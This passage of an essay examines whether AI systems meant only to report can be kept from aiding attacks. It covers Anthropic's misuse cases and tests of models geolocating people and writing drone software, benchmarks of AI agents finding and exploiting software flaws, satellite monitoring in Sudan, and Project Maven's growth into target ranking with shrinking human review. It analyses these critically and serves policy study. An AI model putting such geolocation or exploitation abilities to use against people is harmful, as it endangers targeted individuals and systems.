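Most of these users resemble the militia in the worked example more than the sympathiser. They belonged to a state, worked for one or, according to Anthropic, already had weapons hardware and the expertise to use it. They lacked analysts and programmers. That fits the bottleneck argument, but the cases can't show how common each kind of user is. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and it can only see what happens on its own service, so it would have no record of someone running an open-weight model at home.

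### A risk that policy overlooked

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that policymakers were neglecting these uses. Debate about the misuse of general-purpose AI models concentrated on whether they might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Khlaaf and colleagues considered that danger hypothetical and thought it had drawn attention away from intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armies were already using AI.

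Khlaaf and colleagues argued that focusing on the wrong danger had also led to the wrong rules. An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Almost no model had reached that figure, and a smaller model may be good enough to help find people. Others proposed restricting the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Khlaaf and colleagues replied that neither measure deals with personal data. Companies train general-purpose models on personal information from the web and from data brokers, so data gathered for purposes such as advertising can help produce lists of targets. The group recommended keeping personal data out of training, restricting its sale and transfer, and considering whether to separate military AI from commercial models entirely.

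Some of this has changed. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that computer security and biology are among the best-studied areas of misuse, while most of modern conflict takes place outside those areas. It has published the tests described above and added filters to detect weapons work. Diplomacy has moved more slowly. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) found that the talks on the United Nations' Global Digital Compact largely left out how civilian AI could be turned into a weapon, because military matters were beyond their scope. The forums that do discuss military AI had stayed focused on systems developed for armies, so neither agenda covers well a case such as a militia using a civilian model to find a witness.

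Anthropic's results suggest that removing personal data from training would leave most of a model's ability to locate people intact. When the company gave its models only the pseudonyms of 185 Twitter users, none could locate them more accurately than by guessing New York. The models had apparently not memorised these people. They worked out where users lived from their posts, with help from web searches and general knowledge of dialects and places. Restricting the sale of personal data looks more promising because it removes material that a model would search, though it does nothing about what people post publicly.

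### Lacking the means to act

An obvious objection is that most people who could get such a report can't do much with it. Knowing someone's address doesn't give an attacker a rifle, and a warship's position is of little use to someone without a missile. Anthropic accepts that shortages of materials will still hold many users back.

The reply is convincing for warships but much weaker for individuals, because almost anyone with a car and a kitchen knife can hurt a person whose address they know. P(reach) is therefore already high for many people, and finding the victim may be the only hard part. This is a reason to take targeting software seriously even if one is sceptical about the risk from AI and biological weapons, which require materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information.

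AI may also raise the chance of reaching the target. Anthropic's September tests included writing flight software for simulated drones. Claude Opus 5's software hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80 percent of launches, but its hit rate across all nine settings was only 20 percent. Kimi K3's overall rate was 1.6 percent. No model's software could reliably hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle, and a simulation leaves out most of what goes wrong with real hardware. Still, gains in finding and reaching the target multiply. If a model raised the sympathiser's chance of finding the witness from 2 to 20 percent and the chance of reaching the witness from 1 to 5 percent, the chance of harm would rise 50-fold, from 0.02 percent to 1 percent.

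### A second test: flaws in software

Computer security is a cleaner test of the bottleneck argument because researchers can score finding a flaw separately from using it. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what it shouldn't. An *exploit* is a working way to use that flaw, for example to read a secret file. A tool that finds vulnerabilities but can't exploit them is a report-only system.

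In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 100 tasks based on real flaws in widely used programs. The agents received versions of each program from before and after a security fix, but not the human-readable source code. They had to identify the flaw by triggering it, then use it to obtain a secret from a running copy of the program.

| Model | Found the flaw | Exploited it |
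|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 64% | 0% |

An attacker who relied entirely on Kimi K3 would have known about 64 flaws but not broken into anything. A skilled attacker could have tried to exploit those flaws by hand. A model's skill at finding flaws is also a poor guide to its skill at exploiting them, since Opus 5 found nearly as many flaws as GPT-5.6 but exploited fewer than a third as many.

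AI agents are quickly getting better at exploiting software flaws. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave agents two hours to turn each of 898 known flaws into a working exploit, with the programs' standard defences switched off. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with 15, GPT-5.5 with 120 and Claude Mythos Preview with 157. Wang and colleagues estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow this kind of exploit at all, so Mythos Preview succeeded with about a quarter of the flaws that could be exploited. Agents succeeded much less often with the defences on, but they still exploited some of the flaws.

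When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the two claims separately and found clear evidence for the one about exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

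Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws was harder to judge. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations rose to 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the increase might reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. The security company AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already examined.

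Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false positives and a better sense of which flaws are serious. Part of the reason is that a model that can build an exploit can use it to check that the flaw is real. Removing software's ability to act in order to make it safer may therefore make its reports worse. Checking by acting would be unacceptable in targeting software, because it would mean attacking a nominated target to confirm that the nomination was correct.

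### Defenders gain too

Defenders can use the same reports, and for them finding a flaw is often harder than fixing it. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) cites an experiment on blockchain programs in which GPT-5.2 scored 90.2 percent at repairing flaws when told which mechanism was broken. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3 percent of 300 repair tasks on an existing benchmark, but cautions that the model may have memorized published fixes and that some repairs may only have hidden the symptom. A tool that only finds flaws should help defenders more than attackers if defenders mostly don't know where their flaws are and attackers mostly lack exploits.

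That advantage depends on the defender getting the report first and acting on it. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWE-bench* that an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender must find and fix them all. Fixes also spread slowly. Wijayadi and colleagues recall that almost two months after the disclosure of Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, 3 percent of the secure websites among the million most visited were still vulnerable. AI also makes the attacker's work cheaper. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) notes that finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months, and proposes tracking the price of each step in an attack as economists track the price of a basket of goods. Uren (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes,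 an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believe anyone can confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

Defence is harder still when the target is a person. An attacker's report about a software flaw becomes worthless once the company has fixed the flaw and its customers have installed the update. To make a report of their address worthless, a witness must first learn that a militia has it and then move house. The old photographs and posts that gave the address away may still be online, and may help the militia find the new one.

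## Can a report meant to protect people be kept from those who would attack them?

Human rights researchers also watch armed groups, to warn civilians of an attack or record one for a court. They usually publish their findings, which the armed groups can also read. Researchers can make a report less useful for an attack by holding it back or leaving out details. That works well for evidence, which is still useful years later, but many warnings have to reach civilians while the information could still guide an attack.

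### The Satellite Sentinel Project

In December 2010, about two weeks before southern Sudan voted on independence, the actor George Clooney and the activist John Prendergast launched the Satellite Sentinel Project. They hoped to prevent a new civil war by watching the contested border from space and publicly reporting threats to civilians. The company DigitalGlobe supplied the pictures, and a team led by Nathaniel Raymond at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative analysed them. In a 2023 interview, The Record's *Tracking atrocities in Sudan*, Raymond recalled that the team worked without AI and plotted the range of bombers with string on a laminated map.

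The analysts read news and aid agencies' reports, pointed the satellites at places that outsiders could no longer enter, and compared new pictures with old ones. Raymond, Davies and colleagues (2013) explain in *While We Watched* that they never reported "a tank", only an object "consistent with" a particular type of tank. They had reason to be careful, because the team once mistook longhorn cattle for a mass of infantry moving through a mountain pass towards a village. A colleague from an imagery company pointed out the error.

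The project also made predictions. In March 2011 it issued an alert about Abyei, an area that both north and south claimed. The analysts watched the army build roads for tanks and burn villages, and in May the army invaded. In September they saw at least 3,000 troops, with tanks and attack helicopters, who seemed about to attack the town of Kurmuk. The project's warning gave many people a chance to flee before the town fell, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Clooney’s satellites reveal secrets of Sudan’s army* (2012). Raymond worried afterwards that civilians might have walked into the army if the team had misjudged its direction.

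### The attack on a road crew

On 25 January 2012 the Satellite Sentinel Project published another warning, *Siege*, which described the army encircling the Kauda Valley, a rebel-held part of South Kordofan state. In one area, road crews were within 10 km of completing the roads that tanks would need to enter the valley.

Three days later, rebels in South Kordofan captured 29 Chinese road workers. Another 17 fled and one was missing, according to The World's *Chinese workers kidnapped by Sudan rebels in South Kordofan*. The rebels said they would release the captives when it was safe to do so.

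Nobody has shown that the report led to the attack, although the timing looks bad for the project. The rebels were already fighting in the area and had little need of satellite images to notice people building a road towards their territory, so finding the crew was probably not the bottleneck. The rebels also had a motive without the report. The World's *Satellite photos show Sudan army prepares for major assault on Nuba civilians* quotes the state's governor as saying in October 2011 that the road projects would be "the weapon for defeating the enemies".

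The Chinese workers may not have been building one of the roads in the report, which refers to "Sudanese road crews". CounterVortex's *Sudan* reports that the rebels attacked an encampment, but that their spokesman said they had seized the workers, along with nine soldiers, from a military convoy. A days-old report on road building would have been little help in finding a convoy. *While We Watched*, the Harvard team's own assessment of the project, does not mention the attack.

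There is better evidence that the Sudanese army was reacting to the project's reports. *Crisis Mapping Needs an Ethical Compass* (2012), an essay in Global Brief by Raymond and two colleagues, describes helicopter gunships that took off from an airbase within three hours of a report's release and apparently moved elsewhere. The government denounced the project twice that day. Troops also tried to hide their vehicles soon after a report revealed their position. Raymond and his colleagues ask whether people who map crises sometimes unintentionally give "bad actors" useful intelligence, and warn that even the location of a clinic or a food distribution point can attract violence.

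In the week of the *Siege* report, the army accused the project of helping the rebels. Raymond replied in ReliefWeb's *Satellite Images Show Artillery Barrage in S. Kordofan* that the project was impartial, gave no GPS coordinates and published army positions only where they threatened civilians. But leaving out coordinates may not hide much from people who know the area. That week's images showed soldiers across the Buram-Jau road, about 45 km north of a named refugee camp. Reports limited to threats against civilians can also still be useful to fighters on the civilians' side, because the forces making those threats are their targets.

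### Did the monitoring protect anyone?

It is just as hard to show that the project prevented violence. In early 2011, when the border was fairly quiet, Steve Wood of DigitalGlobe told the journalist Tatalović that it was impossible to say whether the satellites had contributed, though he believed they had helped. Raymond and colleagues concluded in 2013 that the evidence did not show the project had changed the calculations of armed groups or foreign governments. One reason they offered was that governments had their own intelligence, and another was that Clooney and Prendergast's campaign against Sudan's leaders made the project look biased. Ten years later, Raymond still had no method for measuring whether monitoring protects people.

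The project's value as a record is easier to establish. In *Sudan*, Al Achkar, Baker and colleagues combined some 40,000 square kilometres of archived satellite images with more than 2,000 entries from public reports. They documented the intentional destruction of more than 2,000 buildings, most of them apparently homes, and in some places found more damage than anyone had previously reported. Because the images were old, nobody had to choose between publishing quickly and publishing safely.

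The Harvard team left the project in June 2012 to develop technical and ethical standards for this kind of work.

### Precision, delay, recipients and objects

A publisher can choose how precisely a report gives a location, how long to delay it, who receives it and what kinds of object it covers.

Suppose a monitor spots a military convoy travelling at 40 km/h and rounds its position to the nearest 10 km, both north-south and east-west. The true position could then be about 7 km from the published one. If the monitor also waits six hours, the convoy could have driven another 240 km. The greatest possible error is roughly

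error ≈ r + v × t

where r is the error from rounding, v is the speed of the object and t is the delay. Here that comes to 247 km. Knowing the road would narrow the search, but the report would still be of little use for aiming.

Most of the protection in this example comes from the delay, which works only for things that move. For a bridge, v is zero, so a year-old report is as useful for aiming as a new one. Rounding the position hides a building better than delay does, but only if the reader can't find the building some other way. If there is only one hospital within 10 km of the published position, the reader can look up its address on a map.

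An air-raid warning has the opposite needs. A jet flying at 600 km/h covers 100 km in ten minutes, so a warning that arrives six hours late is useless. Rounding the location matters much less, because a siren warns a whole town anyway.

| Use of the report | How fresh it must be | How precise it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Air-raid warning | Minutes | The right town |
| Escape route from a besieged city | Minutes or hours | The right street |
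| Planning aid deliveries | Days | The right village |
| Evidence for a court | Years old is acceptable | The right building |
| Aiming at a moving vehicle | Seconds or minutes | Metres |
| Aiming at a building | Any age, if it is still in use | Metres |

A publisher can therefore give up either precision or timeliness, whichever its readers don't need. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Fire damage to civilian areas in Kauda, South Kordofan, Sudan* (2026) reports burn scars about 1.5 km west of Kauda airport. That location is fairly precise, but the fires had already happened, so it is more useful to an investigator than to an attacker.

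Escape routes are the hardest case, because information about them must be nearly as current and precise as targeting information. In December 2016 the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, asked researchers at Harvard for a way out of eastern Aleppo for about 150 people. Steven Livingston and Jonathan Drake, who took part, write in Good Authority that satellite companies began looking for suitable images within two hours. The images showed that government forces had surrounded the area. The researchers decided not to direct anyone, partly because they would have been responsible if people had moved the wrong way, and partly because a private escape might have disrupted negotiations to evacuate everybody. A general evacuation began about a week later.

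In Aleppo, the researchers could at least have sent a route privately to a small group. A warning for a whole town is much harder to restrict, because anyone with a phone can pass it on and anyone nearby can hear a siren.

Such a warning can still be safe if it describes the attacker's aircraft rather than the people under threat. Hala Systems, a technology company, ran an air-strike warning system in Syria. Observers reported aircraft, software estimated their destinations and arrival times, and people received alerts by siren and phone. A pilot who intercepted an alert would have learned little beyond the position of his own aircraft, and nothing about where people were sheltering. The same alert would be more sensitive if the people below had missiles that could reach the aircraft.

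Cameras along the front line in eastern Ukraine posed a more difficult problem. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe used them to monitor a ceasefire, so it had to film places where the two sides might shoot at each other. Russian-backed authorities said that Ukrainian forces used the cameras to aim. An accusation from one side in a war proves little, but live video of a trench would help a gunner by showing him where his shells were landing. Rounding and delay would have made the video safer, but they would also have made it harder to respond to a violation as it happened, so the remaining protection was to control who could watch.

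### El Fasher and El Obeid

Raymond now runs the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale, which has monitored Sudan's current civil war. He told The Record in 2023 that the lab was still working out how to let perpetrators know it could see them without giving them "an intelligence advantage".

In 2025 the lab followed the siege of El Fasher, the army's last stronghold in Darfur, by the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). BBC's *Barrier being built around besieged Sudan city, satellite images show* describes the earth wall the lab observed around the city, including a 22 km semicircle to the west and north. In September the lab described a convoy of at least 18 light vehicles driving towards El Fasher and said how much of the wall was still open, the Sudan Tribune reported.

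These details carried different risks. The convoy would have left the road by the next day. The gap in the wall would have stayed until somebody closed it, and its location mattered both to people trying to leave and to fighters trying to stop them. The RSF presumably knew where its own wall ended, so it probably learned little about the gap from the report, though publication did reveal what outsiders could see.

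The RSF claimed full control of El Fasher on 26 October. Publicity had not protected the city, but the images helped the lab document the killings that followed. Raymond told AFP that the images were the only way to monitor events on the ground (*In Sudan, satellite images uncover atrocities in El-Fasher*, 2025).

The lab was more guarded about El Obeid, a city the army still held. In January 2026 it reported possible preparations for a siege but withheld further operational details out of concern for civilian safety, according to Dabanga's *Yale Humanitarian Research Lab* (2026). Later that year, it reported that the army had set up at least 14 checkpoints and 50 km of berms and trenches around the city, according to IntelliNews' *Sudanese paramilitary massing for El Obeid assault targeting key civilian infrastructure*. An attacker would want to know about these defences, but a count and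 a total length are much less useful for planning an assault than a map, and RSF troops outside the city could see some of the defences for themselves.

Some findings lose their purpose if the publisher makes them vague. *Evidence of Military Assistance to RSF at ENDF Base in Asosa, Ethiopia* (Andersen, Chausse and colleagues, 2026) names the base's location in its title. Without naming the base, the case that the RSF was getting help there would have been much weaker. Waiting a few weeks to publish would not have hidden the base from anyone who wanted to attack it, because a base doesn't move.

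### When satellite companies withhold images

Most of these monitors rely on commercial satellites, so a supplier can also decide what they see and when. This happened on an unusual scale after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, gives the fullest account.

The American company Planet Labs photographs most of the Earth's land every day. On 6 March it began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Within a week it had extended the delay to two weeks and the area to all of Iran and nearby allied bases. The company said it had consulted experts inside and outside government, and wanted to stop adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians. On 4 April it began indefinitely withholding images of the region taken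 from about 9 March onward, with case-by-case exceptions. This time it said the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images voluntarily.

Another big American supplier, Vantor, also restricted access, but said that it was following its own policy and had received no explicit request.

The government could have tried to order the restrictions. American satellite companies have needed a licence since 1992, and the licence lets the government make them withhold images for national security, a power called *shutter control*. The government has never formally used this power. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. Since 2020, the rules have limited any such order to the smallest area and shortest period necessary,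 but this limit presumably doesn't apply to voluntary requests.

There is no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American company. It had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024, and news organisations reported that it was receiving images from China and targeting data from Russia. The restrictions may still have made Iran's work harder, since few suppliers can match Planet's daily coverage. But they could not have hidden the American bases, whose locations were already well known. A delay is more useful for hiding what changes at a base, such as which aircraft are parked there or whether a missile hit the right building. Checking whether a missile hit is the "assess" step of the kill chain, and an attacker needs the answer quickly to decide whether to fire again.

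Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, thought a two-week delay solved the targeting problem and doubted that an indefinite one added anything. He guessed that the real reason for the longer restriction was embarrassment over what the images had revealed. Bill Greer, a former project manager at the company that became Vantor, also suspected the government wanted to restrict what the public could see. Neither had direct evidence of the motive, and the government agencies *CJR* contacted did not explain it.

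It is clearer that journalists and businesses lost access. In the first days of the war, journalists had used commercial images to show damage to American bases and to investigate a strike on a school that killed 175 people. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people are still disputing what happened. Even Planet's original four-day delay was longer than that. Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East* says that some business-intelligence clients were reportedly furious, and that a researcher found that images available one day had disappeared the next.

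The restrictions led journalists to look for other images. Some used free, lower-resolution ones from the European Copernicus satellites, while others bought sharper ones from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. Although the United States was fighting Iran, the *Washington Post* used pictures that Iran had released of its own strikes, and checked them against Copernicus images and older ones from Planet. It found 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

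Restricting who receives information can also hurt the people under attack. In 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because it feared Russia would exploit them. The following year, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images the American government had bought, after President Trump paused intelligence and aid to the country.

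Greer has since co-founded Common Space, a non-profit that wants to launch a satellite for humanitarian workers and journalists. It would need a base outside American control to avoid the same kind of blackout, and its own safeguards to keep the images from people who would use them for an attack.

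## Do systems built only to report stay that way?

A limit on what software can do protects people only while its owners keep the limit in place. The longest-running public example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label objects in drone video. By 2026 the software that grew out of it could also combine intelligence from many sources, propose targets and suggest which weapon to use on each, although people still approved the strikes.

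### Google's defence and the letters of 2018

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work approved Project Maven in April 2017, when American drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. The first algorithms picked out objects such as people and vehicles. Analysts decided what those people were doing and whether it mattered. Google joined as a contractor later that year, and the contract became public in March 2018. A Google spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only", as Gray reported in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018).

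More than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition asking the company to cancel the contract and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned. The signers objected to the purpose of the work, so pointing to a human reviewer doesn't answer their objection.

In an open letter reproduced in casilli.fr's *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018), scholars who supported the employees acknowledged that reports on Maven emphasised the role of analysts. But they warned that once commanders saw the software as reliable, "it will be tempting to attenuate or even remove human review". They also noted plans to install image analysis on armed drones, and thought it would then be only a short step to drones that kill without supervision.

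The work continued after Google let the contract expire in March 2019. According to an email obtained by The Intercept, another company took over and ran some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms until early 2020, when Apple bought the company that was maintaining them.

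Kraus was reviewing *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson that draws on more than 200 interviews and shows that the project's leaders had larger plans from the start. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson explains that Work saw AI as a route to autonomy, including a system that would identify targets and pair them with weapons. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven until 2021, imagined a white dot on a digital map that a soldier could click to get the coordinates and attack. The team was also trying early on to put AI on the drones themselves. Officials said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting.

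Google's statement may have been accurate about the software it supplied. But Maven's founders wanted much of what followed, so the project is weak evidence that reporting systems drift into new roles without anyone planning it. It is better evidence that a system's current capabilities reveal little about how its owner intends to use it.

### Early use in Somalia and the strike at Barisha

The Maven team sent its first algorithms to an American base in Somalia in December 2017. The software analysed each frame of video separately, so a label would appear when it recognised an object and vanish when it missed the object in the next frame. Manson writes that the operators found this distracting and disconnected the software.

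Someone from the project then worked alongside the operators and persuaded them to try again. They had to settle details such as whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the analysts had missed. Even so, more than half of the software's detections were wrong, according to Kraus. At this stage the software helped only with the "find" step of the kill chain, and people carried out the other steps.

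A detection could still lead directly to an attack. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian harm.

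The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a person made the mistake of treating the people in it as a threat. A reviewer can remove false targets from a list, but the software had added this vehicle to the list, and without that the three men might well have driven on unnoticed. It is unclear what the commander could see or how long there was to decide, so it is hard to say whether this was an honest error or carelessness.

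### Did Maven increase civilian harm in Somalia?

Shabibi's investigation, published with The Intercept in November 2026, also looked for an effect across many strikes. It compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia from the two years before Maven arrived with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

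| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is fairly weak. Civilians were reportedly harmed in about nine strikes (one in seven) before Maven arrived and just over 30 (one in five) afterwards, and with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance.

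The investigation doesn't claim to have isolated the software's effect, and looser rules for strikes are an obvious rival explanation. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led American special operations in Africa until June 2017, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for targeting someone had "changed dramatically", and that the command then carried out strikes it previously would not have.

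The looser rules applied for about the last nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period, so the comparison can't separate their effect from Maven's. Comparing those nine months with the period after Maven arrived would be fairer, but would leave even fewer strikes to count.

There are other reasons to doubt that Maven was the main cause. The operators had disconnected it for part of the "after" period. Since then, the number of strikes has also changed with the rules. DeCamp (2026), in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports a record 124 strikes in 2025, after Trump loosened the rules again. That was more than the total under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden, even though Maven had spread through the American military during Biden's term.

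The death counts are uncertain too. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported Airwars' estimate that 71 to 139 civilians had been killed in Somalia since 2007, while the American military admitted to two. The newer minimum figures add up to 104 for just four of those years, so Airwars has presumably revised its records upward.

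Maven may still have contributed, because better detection and looser rules can reinforce each other. Bolduc said the military treated any man of fighting age as a legitimate target if he was seen with suspected members of the armed group al-Shabab in an area considered supportive of it. Africa Command disputed this. If Bolduc was right, software that found more men would have supplied more targets even if all its detections were correct.

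The investigation's more modest conclusion is easier to defend. In the Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Maven's supporters believe it can do both, and one member of its team claimed that the ten civilians killed by the American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if resistance from Google had not delayed the software. That strike did not involve Maven, so the claim is a guess about what the software would have detected. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't properly test either side's claims.

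### From labelling video to proposing targets

After Google left, Cukor asked the data-analysis company Palantir to build the digital map he had wanted. The map became the *Maven Smart System*, a single display for drone video, satellite images and other intelligence. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020.

The system's first major use came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The algorithms at first performed badly with snow and tanks, and the Americans had contractors retrain them, sometimes overnight. By May the corps was regularly sending Ukraine "points of interest", a term chosen to avoid calling them targets. Each typically included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. With Maven's help, the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. The Ukrainians did the firing, sometimes within seconds of an American finding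 the target.

The military came to depend on Maven while it was still less accurate than people, although the scholars had expected commanders to relax human review once the software proved reliable. According to Manson's book, the first models were less than 30 percent accurate in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that Maven was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures are dated, and there appear to be no comparable public ones for the software in use in 2026. But they suggest that speed and convenience were enough to persuade users to rely on Maven.

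By 2026 the system had a part in nearly every step of the kill chain.

| Step | Maven in 2017 and 2018 | Maven Smart System in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Labels objects in drone video | Detects possible targets using images, radar and other intelligence |
| Fix | Analysts do this | Shows locations on a shared map |
| Track | Mostly analysts | Tracks targets |
| Target | People do this | Lists and ranks targets, and recommends weapons and the unit best placed to attack; people approve |
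| Engage | People do this | People order the attack |
| Assess | People do this | Reviews damage reports and proposes new targets |

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, demonstrated the system in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes how a user could, with a few clicks, mark an object on the map as a detection and move it into a workflow. The software then proposed ways to attack it, and the user could select one and act on it "all from one system". Some of this relied on Anthropic's Claude, which was added to the system in late 2024. Claude sped up later work such as listing and ranking targets, but did not find them in images. After a dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon recruited other companies to replace Claude.

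American forces used the system in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. According to official figures, they struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Manson cautions that AI may not be the reason for the high numbers. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officers supposedly reviewed every target before a strike, though critics questioned how carefully, particularly after a strike on a school in Minab.

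On 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a *program of record* by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and is about as permanent as a Pentagon program can be. An earlier version of Maven had gained the same status at an intelligence agency in 2023. The Pentagon had also raised the limit on Palantir's contract from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025. Feinberg's memo put AI at the centre of a plan to link sensors and "shooters", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

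DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official who distinguished a platform for sharing intelligence from one for commanding forces. The official said that with Maven's new status, the military could start "doing targeting off of it, rather than just coming up with targets" for people to review.

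### Why the pressure to act grows

A report about a moving target soon goes out of date, so it is more useful the sooner someone acts on it. Once software can find a truck in seconds, most of the delay comes from what people do next.

Suppose a unit needs 60 minutes to find a truck, 20 to copy its position into other systems, 30 to choose a weapon and 10 for the commander's review. The review takes 8 percent of the two hours. If software cuts each of the first three steps to one minute, the whole process takes 13 minutes, and the same 10-minute review takes 77 percent of it. Anyone trying to save more time will look at the review next, even though it is the main safeguard.

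Connecting a report to a weapon can also be easy. A system that reports coordinates already provides what many weapons need, and if the same software lists the available weapons, passing the coordinates along may take only a click. Maven became easier for Ukraine to use once the country had American rocket launchers that fire GPS-guided missiles.

Putting the software on the weapon has been much harder. The Pentagon tried to adapt Maven's algorithms so that drones could recognise Chinese warships. The algorithms sometimes worked in demonstrations, but they could lose track of a ship when sea spray got on the lens. Different drones needed different connections, algorithms arrived late, and manufacturers preferred their own software. The scholars were right that the Pentagon would try this, but autonomous drones have been more than a "short step" away, at least for Maven.

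The writer Gwern Branwen made a general argument about this pressure in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), which disputes the hope that AI can safely remain a tool of the kind Karnofsky described. Branwen argued that organisations that let AI act will tend to outcompete those that have a person approve every step, because human approval is slow and expensive. Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, what to compute next and which experiments to try, while a tool has to work with whatever people give it.

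The economic argument fits Maven fairly well. Officers liked the system because it saved time, and its supporters often justified it by citing the danger of falling behind China. Kraus reports that General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, told Manson that a country's adversaries would in effect make the choice for it.

The argument about intelligence is less convincing for targeting, because a system can learn from its actions only if it gets feedback on whether they were right. A chess program always gets the result of the game, but a targeting system would often have to rely on the military's own account of who died. In Somalia, Africa Command had admitted two civilian deaths when Airwars had counted at least 71. A system trained on Africa Command's record would have learned to treat almost every strike as correct, and letting it act more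 often would not have fixed that.

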